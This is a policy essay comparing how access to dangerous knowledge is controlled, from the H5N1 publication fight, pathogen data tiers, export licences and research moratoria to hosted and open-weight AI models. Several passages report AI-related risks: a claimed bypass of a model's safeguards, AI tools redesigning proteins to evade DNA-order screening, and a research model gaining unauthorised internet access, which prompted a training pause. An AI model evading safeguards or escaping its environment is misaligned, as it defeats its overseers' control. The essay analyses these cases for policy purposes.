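The developer of a hosted model avoids much of this problem because users never receive the model. If 200 customers each have a 0.5% chance of misusing it in a year, the developer should expect about one offender. That person gets some harmful answers before the developer notices and closes the account, but cannot pass the model itself to anyone else.

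Hosting also lets a developer give some users more access than others. It can check a customer's identity and employer, then answer a vaccine laboratory's questions that it would refuse from an anonymous account. It can also watch for suspicious patterns across requests that look harmless one at a time. And it can use staged release, giving access to a small group first, then widening it as evidence comes in or narrowing it again if the evidence is bad.

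OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, an early use of this approach. It published the weights of larger and larger versions, so it could not take any stage back. It shared the largest version with a few research groups before releasing it to everyone. Two recent Brown University graduates replicated that version in August 2019, about three months before OpenAI published the original.

Developers now use hosted access for much more capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to offer its new Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Those organisations had about two months' head start before 9 June, when Anthropic made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, available to the public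 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

It is hard to tell how much approved users gained from access to Mythos. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The jump in exploiting flaws supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, since attackers benefit most from that ability. The benefit to defenders is less certain, though a working attack can help them decide which flaws to repair first.

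A developer can also restrict one of a model's abilities and release the rest. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release Astra widely but to let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities at first. The editors of *Science* had no comparable option in 2012, because a printed methods section is the same for every reader.

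### What to do with a model's discoveries

Restricting who can use a model does not settle who should hear about the discoveries made with it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that protect data online. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, which proves who signed a digital message and was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere.

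Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both in July 2026 at little risk. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, and publication led its designers to withdraw it the next day, before anyone came to depend on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more guarded about later discoveries. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards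 to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The findings themselves resemble the flu mutations, because anyone who learns them can pass them on. Safeguards on the companies' hosted models will not stop people from sharing the findings or from discovering the same weaknesses with another model. An open-weight model good enough at mathematics could rediscover them for a user without any company monitoring the work.

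The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would build stronger methods.

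Careful disclosure is easier in computer security than it was for H5N1. At first, only the people who maintain the affected product need the details. They are easy to identify, and once they fix the flaw, most of the reason for secrecy is gone. Disclosure is harder in cryptography because replacing a widely used method can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a weakness becomes known, so a later fix does not protect them.

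The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging who should know. It protects American government systems but breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. Osterholm had complained of a similar conflict when NIH, which had paid for the flu experiments, organised the meeting on whether to publish them.

### Tiers for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed in some detail how to restrict access to dangerous biological data. They would sort new data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data. They would not restrict data that are already public.

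| Level | Kind of data | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Users whose activity the provider logs and monitors |
| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and severity, for families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
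| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance |

A list of mutations that help bird flu spread between mammals would presumably belong in level 4 if a laboratory produced it today.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. The data stay on a secured computer, approved researchers send in programs to run on them, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a service in England, already gives researchers this kind of access to health records. If a researcher trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, the operators would also keep its weights inside the environment.

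Such an environment works like a hosted model, because people can use the data without taking a copy. It might have solved part of the NSABB's problem. A flu laboratory could have submitted the genetic sequence of a virus from a sick bird and learned whether it contained worrying changes, without receiving the list of those changes. A dishonest user could try to reconstruct the list by submitting many sequences, which is one reason to limit and log requests. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy data that no legitimate project would need, so that anyone who opens it triggers an alarm.

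They would have an independent board of specialists in AI, biology, security, law and ethics write the rules. The board would be separate from NIH, which they consider too close to the scientists it funds. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, reviewers would have to answer by a deadline, and applicants could appeal. These provisions respond to complaints about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

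The tiers rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how well a variant spreads, to become good at designing dangerous ones. That may be wrong, because some existing models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will survive and multiply. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the higher tiers will achieve less.

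They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because health workers then need data quickly. This is sensible, but nobody could restore the secrecy afterwards. The H5N1 outbreak in American cattle might have been enough to make data on that virus permanently public.

A small version of the system the NSABB wanted now exists. Researchers at Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience found that AI tools could redesign proteins to evade some of the checks DNA companies run on orders. *Science* published the study in October 2025, but the researchers left the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva that checks who each applicant is and why they want the material. This was easier to arrange than it would have been for the flu papers, because the DNA companies, which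 had the most urgent need, had received improved screening software before publication.

### Who gets left out

Every such system excludes some people who would have done good work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that science should be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. He said that open sharing had helped biological AI tools improve quickly. He also said that researchers should consider not doing the work at all if the likely harm is severe enough.

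Money is another barrier. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, favoured a range of access rules, from full release of low-risk tools to hosted use of riskier ones, but warned that independent academics and small start-ups could not afford to run such systems without government help. A university in a poor country may also struggle to prove its credentials to a foreign committee, although it may be closest to the next outbreak. Charging large companies for access and subsidising small laboratories would help with the cost, but would not help applicants whom the committee does not know or trust.

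Reviewers can also become too cautious. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the same workshop that the people who reviewed the protein study before publication disagreed widely about the risk. The most cautious had an outsized influence, because the researchers kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. A committee that gives each member a veto over access would similarly give its most cautious members outsized influence.

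The firm that sells a hosted model usually decides who can use it. Anthropic chose the organisations in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chooses its trusted testers. Such a firm could favour important customers over competitors, critics or the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Axios points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were careful. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to someone outside the firm would make these decisions fairer, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. A government could run the process instead, though applicants from countries it distrusts would probably fare no better.

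Restricted access also depends on the host's security. A criminal can use a false identity or take over an approved customer's account, and a competitor can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them. The worst case is theft of the weights, so a host has to protect them, even from its own staff, as carefully as it screens its customers.

### When the weights leave the server

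Developers have tried giving weights only to approved people. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan, where anybody could download it. Meta had checked applicants' credentials, but each successful applicant received a complete file that was easy to copy. The flu sharing system would also have depended on every recipient to keep the secret.

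Restricted access can still be useful before an open release. A developer might host a model for a few months, let security teams use it to find and repair flaws, and study how people try to misuse it. This raises q, the chance in the waiting formula that a delay will reveal a danger. But a trial that reveals no danger is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because users of a hosted model face its safeguards and know the company may be watching. The developer would still need a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

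Once a model's weights are public, the only things left to restrict are those the model lacks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tighter control of the most dangerous pathogen data would make it safer to release biological models openly. That protection lasts only while the data stay secret and are too difficult or expensive for attackers to produce themselves.

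## Export licences for papers and models

The NSABB could only advise Fouchier not to publish, but the Dutch government used export controls to threaten him with prison. The US Commerce Department also used export controls in June 2026 to restrict access to two AI models.

### The Dutch licence

Several Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for this. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, recalled that an export licence seemed to be the only means available (van der Bruggen 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*, slides for a meeting on the biological weapons treaty).

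A European Union regulation of 2009 lists dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and the technology for producing them. Anyone who sends a listed item out of the EU needs a licence from their national government, and "technology" includes written methods. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), no European government had ever applied this requirement to a manuscript submitted to a journal.

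The Dutch government first used its power gently, licensing a small group of health experts to see the details under strict conditions for the WHO meeting in February 2012. On 7 March the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required a licence, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports.

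In April, Fouchier said he would send his revised paper to *Science* without applying for an export licence, because he did not want to create a precedent. He argued that once the journal had the paper, the American right to free speech would let it publish regardless of what the Dutch government wanted. A ministry spokeswoman said that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012).

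On 23 April the Dutch government held its own meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received it without conditions on 27 April. Henk Bleker, the minister responsible, said he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety. He also cited the NSABB's new advice and the US government's decision to follow it (CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012)). The licence requirement gave the Dutch government time to decide, but a week after the US government it reached the same decision.

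Erasmus Medical Center sued anyway, hoping to overturn the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received his licence and published his paper, so he had lost only legal fees. The appeal court held that judges could not rule on the matter merely because it might be important in a future case, so the Haarlem court should never have heard it.

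The outcome rid Erasmus of an unfavourable ruling, while the government told parliament that the licensing system still stood and that a licence requirement was not a ban (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)* (2015)). Van der Bruggen thought the 2011 rules still applied in practice. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he said that scientists who object should go to court before they apply for a licence. Few would want to, since a case can take years and their rivals would keep publishing.

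### Who decides what is basic research

The EU regulation exempts information that is already public. It also exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not primarily for a specific practical aim. Fouchier claimed both exemptions. Charatsis sets out the arguments from the Haarlem judgment in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

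Fouchier said that his group had been looking for the general genetic principles that let flu viruses travel through the air. The techniques had been in print since 2000, and the mutations had appeared in the viruses of earlier pandemics. The government answered that the individual experiments had practical objectives, even if the overall purpose was general. It added that familiar methods could produce new results, and that the journal's interest in the paper showed these were new.

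The court agreed with the government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, that judges should narrowly interpret exemptions from a law against weapons, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. It accepted that licensing could delay research but gave higher priority to preventing the spread of weapons.

Fouchier's claim that the experiments were basic research was awkward because he had also defended them for their practical benefits to surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Other scientists will have the same difficulty, since the more useful they say a risky experiment is, the less basic it sounds. The court's test is also hard to apply. The definition of basic research comes from a manual for collecting statistics on research spending, and Charatsis doubts that it is much use for deciding what is dangerous.

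American rules largely avoid the distinction between basic and applied research, because their exemption for openly shared research covers both. Kawaoka therefore published in *Nature* without an export licence. The American test is clearer, but it depends on whether research is shared openly rather than on how dangerous it is, so a paper on a deadly virus can pass.

The Dutch academy wanted a small, permanent and independent board to advise on such cases. According to van der Bruggen, the government preferred to rely on its export control and biosecurity offices. He objected that both belong to the government and that dual-use research raises questions beyond export control.

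A list of controlled items can cover low-risk work and still miss new threats. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens, and hardly any of these can be as worrying as Fouchier's. Fouchier was also planning experiments on H7N9, another bird flu, which had killed 43 people in China in 2013. He pointed out that H7N9 was not on the list, so the Haarlem ruling did not cover it (CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date much faster.

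### Published weights in American law

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They do not cover published information or software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.

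In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It left out open-weight models because BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence outweighed the risks at that time. It also left out any closed model less capable than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, a weakness that DeepSeek's tiers share.

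Under this rule, a company would often have needed a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to one trusted laboratory abroad, but would not have needed one to post them publicly.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The new administration said the rule stifled American innovation. A year later, when Commerce wanted to restrict two models, the control list had no entry for weights.

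### The June 2026 directive

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off access for everyone.

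BIS can require a single company to obtain a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could let the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

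There were also doubts about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have meant to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so this control would affect only foreign employees who handle them.
- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would not obviously justify blocking all the others.
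- Access to the running model is what the letter seems to have targeted, and it is far from clear that this is an export at all.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes further into the third problem. A foreigner's use of a model inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" technology to that person. A user of a hosted model never sees the weights or the code. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and said that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

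The government's best reply is probably that users can take some of the technology through distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. But anyone with enough patience can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

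Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised them as free of borders.

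But the letter was not a complete failure for the government, which obtained extra safeguards. This was possible only because Anthropic could still change the models or switch them off. If the company had posted the weights on 9 June, it could not have complied with the letter three days later.

### How a licence can favour full release

In 2012, an agreement to limit access to the flu papers brought them under American export controls, which full publication would have avoided. Limiting access to an AI model can also bring it under export controls that open release would avoid, as the table shows.

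| What the holder does | Flu paper under Dutch rules | Pathogen data under American rules | Weights of a large closed model under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares it privately with a few foreign experts | Needs a licence if they are outside the EU | May need a licence | Often needed a licence |
| Publishes it for everyone | Needs a licence, unless the work is basic research | Generally needs no licence | Needed no licence |
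| Passes on a copy after publication | Needs no licence | Needs no licence | Needed no licence |

The Dutch rules avoid part of the problem because they apply to publishing itself, but they no longer apply once the information is public. The American rules restrict a cautious person more than someone who publishes everything.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes a current example in detail: safety testing. A developer may want outside specialists to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best specialists are foreign. The results are confidential, so they do not count as published, and sharing them with foreigners may require a licence even inside the United States.

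The Commerce Department lets companies share certain biological technology without a licence with the 43 members of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. The State Department's rules on information about militarised pathogens make no such exception for allies. A licence can take a month or more, and developers often want to finish their tests within weeks, so they can wait, leave out the foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. OpenAI complained to the White House about this in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation for such tests.

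Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel want the government to make an exception for genuine safety testing, with checks on who takes part. They also point out that export law can encourage testing, because a developer may be responsible if its public model outputs controlled information to foreigners. That gives the developer a reason to test for such outputs beforehand.

No developer is known to have published weights to escape a licence, and companies usually have stronger commercial reasons for deciding whether to publish. Licensing is more likely to do harm through delays and restrictions that make careful sharing less attractive.

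Enemark proposes a permit for "targeted export" of research papers. A government unsure whether to allow publication could let the author send the findings to selected scientists, instead of having to choose between full publication and censorship. The Dutch had already done something similar for the experts in Geneva. A government could also permit AI developers to share weights and test results with approved evaluators in several countries before deciding on a release. Somebody would still have to choose the recipients and keep the material secure, which is where the American plan for the flu papers failed.

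### Free speech

Fouchier was right that an American journal would be difficult to stop. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. They have occasionally allowed it, as in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

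In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges ruled that the program's source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The full appeal court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

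Weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because people can't read billions of numbers the way they can read a program. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and a court might see this as scientific communication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections regardless.

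A law that set a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge seems sensible even apart from the risk of losing in court. It would protect developers from officials who dislike them, and give officials a better defence when they refused a licence. The June letter gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. The Haarlem ruling shows that judges elsewhere may allow governments more discretion, so courts in different countries could disagree about whether the same licence requirement is lawful.

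### Where a licence could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". That is plausible wherever an AI project depends on something a government can still withhold.

The most direct control is to require developers to get a licence before they post the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. A government could grant the licence only after a worst-case test like OpenAI's or a period of hosted use, with the length of that period based on how long defenders need. Z.ai chose two weeks for GLM-5.3, but a licensing office could require longer. To do this through export law, the United States would have to narrow its exclusion for published software and survive the free-speech challenge.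 The licence would also be useless if the weights leaked while the office was deciding.

Export controls can also cover chips. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A chip has to cross a border, where customs officers can sometimes stop it. But some chips still get through. After Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of distilling a rival American system and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). If he is right, the controls did not keep Moonshot from using the chips, though they may have made its work slower or more expensive.

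Chip controls also hinder training more than use, because some open-weight models, as Hedlin notes, are small enough to run on a personal device. Once an attacker has downloaded one of these models, an export office can't prevent its use by refusing a licence.

A government can also punish a company. After the accusations against Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which would restrict what American firms could supply to the company. Such penalties might discourage a later release, but they would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. Bessent was objecting to the theft of American technology, so that threat would not apply to a Chinese company that developed a dangerous model entirely by itself.

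None of these measures lets Washington stop a Chinese developer from posting weights. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. This is a strong argument against banning a model that is already public, and a weaker one against requiring a licence for an unreleased American model, because nobody abroad has a copy yet. But most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so a purely American licence would mainly restrain developers who are behind.

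Only the Chinese government could require licences from Chinese developers, and it has not decided how far to restrict them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating Xi's encouragement as settled policy, because Chinese leaders habitually insist on both development and security. If Beijing began to review weights before release, an American licence would become much more useful, because when one country refused to license a model, developers in the other might not be free to publish an equivalent.

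## Moratoria on research and on release

A moratorium temporarily halts a whole kind of research, funding or release, whereas an export office decides on one paper or one model at a time. Gain-of-function research has gone through three moratoria since 2012. All three stopped experiments, but none stopped people from reading finished papers, and *Nature* and *Science* published the ferret papers during the first.

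An AI developer can likewise stop training a model or withhold a finished one, but only before it posts the weights.

| | Flu researchers' pause | US funding pause | US suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 January 2012 | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who called it | 39 flu researchers | The Obama administration | President Trump, by executive order |
| What it stopped | Experiments likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and work with live viruses that already spread between ferrets | New federal money for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily airborne | Federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
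| Planned length | 60 days | Under a year | Until a new policy, due in 120 days |
| Actual length | A year | Three years and two months | Still in force in September 2026 |
| Condition for ending | At first a date, later clear safety rules | A new policy on funding such work | Published guidance and an independent review body |

### The flu researchers' pause

The researchers announced their pause in a letter that both journals published. They promised to stop experiments but made no promise about publication. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Keim had promoted the idea together with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they were worried about governments stopping this kind of research.

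They took their model partly from the 1970s, when biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium on some of these experiments to 1974–1976 and calls it the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States.

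In 1975 about 140 biologists and other professionals met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to keep some experiments on hold and to let others go ahead under stricter containment. Gottron and Shea write that this calmed many public fears, though not all, and that NIH based its rules for such research on the agreement. The organisers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda, which made their task easier. Better containment is a good way to address the risk of accidents, but it can't stop someone from misusing a published method.

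Osterholm welcomed the sixty-day pause but thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in that time. The WHO panel in Geneva asked the researchers to extend the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and they agreed. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had done this and that waiting for all of them was unreasonable. But the countries had reached different answers. Canada's public health agency required the highest level of laboratory containment for such viruses, while a Dutch commission thought an enhanced version of the next level down was adequate.

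In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over. The United States and Japan had not finished their rules, so Kawaoka had to keep waiting. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)).

During the year of the moratorium, the WHO issued safety guidance, containment was reviewed in several countries, and the claimed benefits came under closer scrutiny. Ebright still called ending the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because there had been no independent assessment of the risks and benefits. *Nature*, which had supported publication, also regretted in an editorial that nobody had done a formal, quantitative risk assessment of the kind common in nuclear power. Osterholm thought the research should go ahead, but complained that there was still no safe way to share its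 results.

### The funding pause

In the summer of 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories revived the argument. They showed that even respected laboratories made serious mistakes, and a mistake with a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic. A working group's draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) notes that the accidents did not involve gain-of-function experiments.

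The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for some work on flu viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Agencies stopped contract work covered by the pause and asked scientists who already held grants to stop voluntarily. Computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes and most monitoring of wild viruses could continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final number was 21, and ten of these later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

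Officials had allowed six months for advice and three for writing a policy. During the pause, NIH paid the company Gryphon Scientific for the kind of assessment that had been missing in 2013. The assessment ran to about 1,000 pages but did not give the absolute risk of an accident, which NIH had asked for.

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain why their firm could not calculate the absolute risk of a laboratory accident. Human error was the largest part of the risk. They estimated, for example, that a laboratory worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories, so they borrowed most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had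 no complete record of laboratory accidents and near misses, or even of how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

Gryphon could therefore say only how much riskier an altered virus was than a natural one. The NSABB's working group pointed out that a tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large risk may matter a great deal. The result also depended on which natural virus Gryphon chose for comparison. It first compared altered flu viruses with the 1918 strain, which makes almost any increase in risk look small. Developers who judge a model by its marginal risk face the same difficulty when they choose a baseline.

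Most of the missing data would have been cheap to collect. Ritterson and Casagrande suggested spending $5 million a year on it, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget. The NSABB advised the government to consider a system for recording accidents, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address the gap. The government ended the pause without collecting the data it had spent more than two years identifying as necessary.

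The pause helped narrow the argument. The working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: work that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Under the framework HHS adopted on 19 December 2017, a panel from across the department reviews such proposals before they are funded, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Francis Collins, still the director of NIH, did not consider this a particularly significant change.

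CIDRAP News' *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports two complaints about how the pause ended. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would have liked to see the new reviews working before the government lifted the pause. Osterholm objected that the framework required scientists to communicate their results responsibly but did not specify which results they should withhold, or from whom. That question had started the dispute in 2011 and remained unresolved after both halts.

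### The 2025 suspension

The executive order of May 2025 required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the White House issued a new policy. That policy, issued in July 2026, about ten months late, banned federal funding for such work. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still keeps the suspended projects from going to review until agencies have issued guidance, due within 120 days, and set up an independent review body, due within 90 days.

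NIH first had to decide which projects the order covered. Its leadership asked NIAID for every project that might fit the definition. NIAID's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged harmless. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

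About half of the 40 or so suspended projects were on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, many of them for basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system. Tuberculosis kills a great many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule meant to keep research from starting a pandemic. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the new policy published by 虎嗅网, reports that the order also stopped some antibody work with no direct connection to a pathogen. In addition to the suspended projects, Memoli had flagged 172 awards, on all subjects, for possible suspension.

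Memoli's decision had some merit. NIAID had funded the projects, so its staff had a conflict of interest in clearing them, similar to the one Osterholm complained of in 2012. A broad list is also reasonable for a few weeks while an independent body reviews it. But no such body existed, and all the projects on the list stayed on hold for more than a year. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology protested in a letter (ASM) that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests, and that the research had already gone through a high level of review.

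### Accidents and misuse

A halt to experiments works best against accidents, because while it lasts nobody makes new viruses that could escape. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of these experiments, worried less about faulty equipment than about a laboratory worker who becomes infected and goes home. "A human is better at spreading viruses than an aerosol," he told the medical news outlet STAT.

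A research moratorium does less to prevent the misuse of information. Fouchier and Kawaoka could not repeat their experiments during the voluntary pause, but from June 2012 anyone could read their methods. A halt can only prevent new results, though it is still useful because it comes earlier than redaction. Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, observes that many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results by the time the NSABB saw the papers, and asks whether publication is the right stage to intervene.

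AI development carries risks of both accident and misuse. A model can cause an accident while its developer is still training or testing it, for instance by escaping its test environment into other computers. Stopping the training run addresses that risk in much the same way as closing a laboratory does. But the main worry about open weights is that people will misuse a finished model, and a pause in training helps with this only by delaying the next one. To prevent misuse of a finished model, the developer has to withhold its weights.

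### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). When it resumed, it ran frontier training without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks in August.

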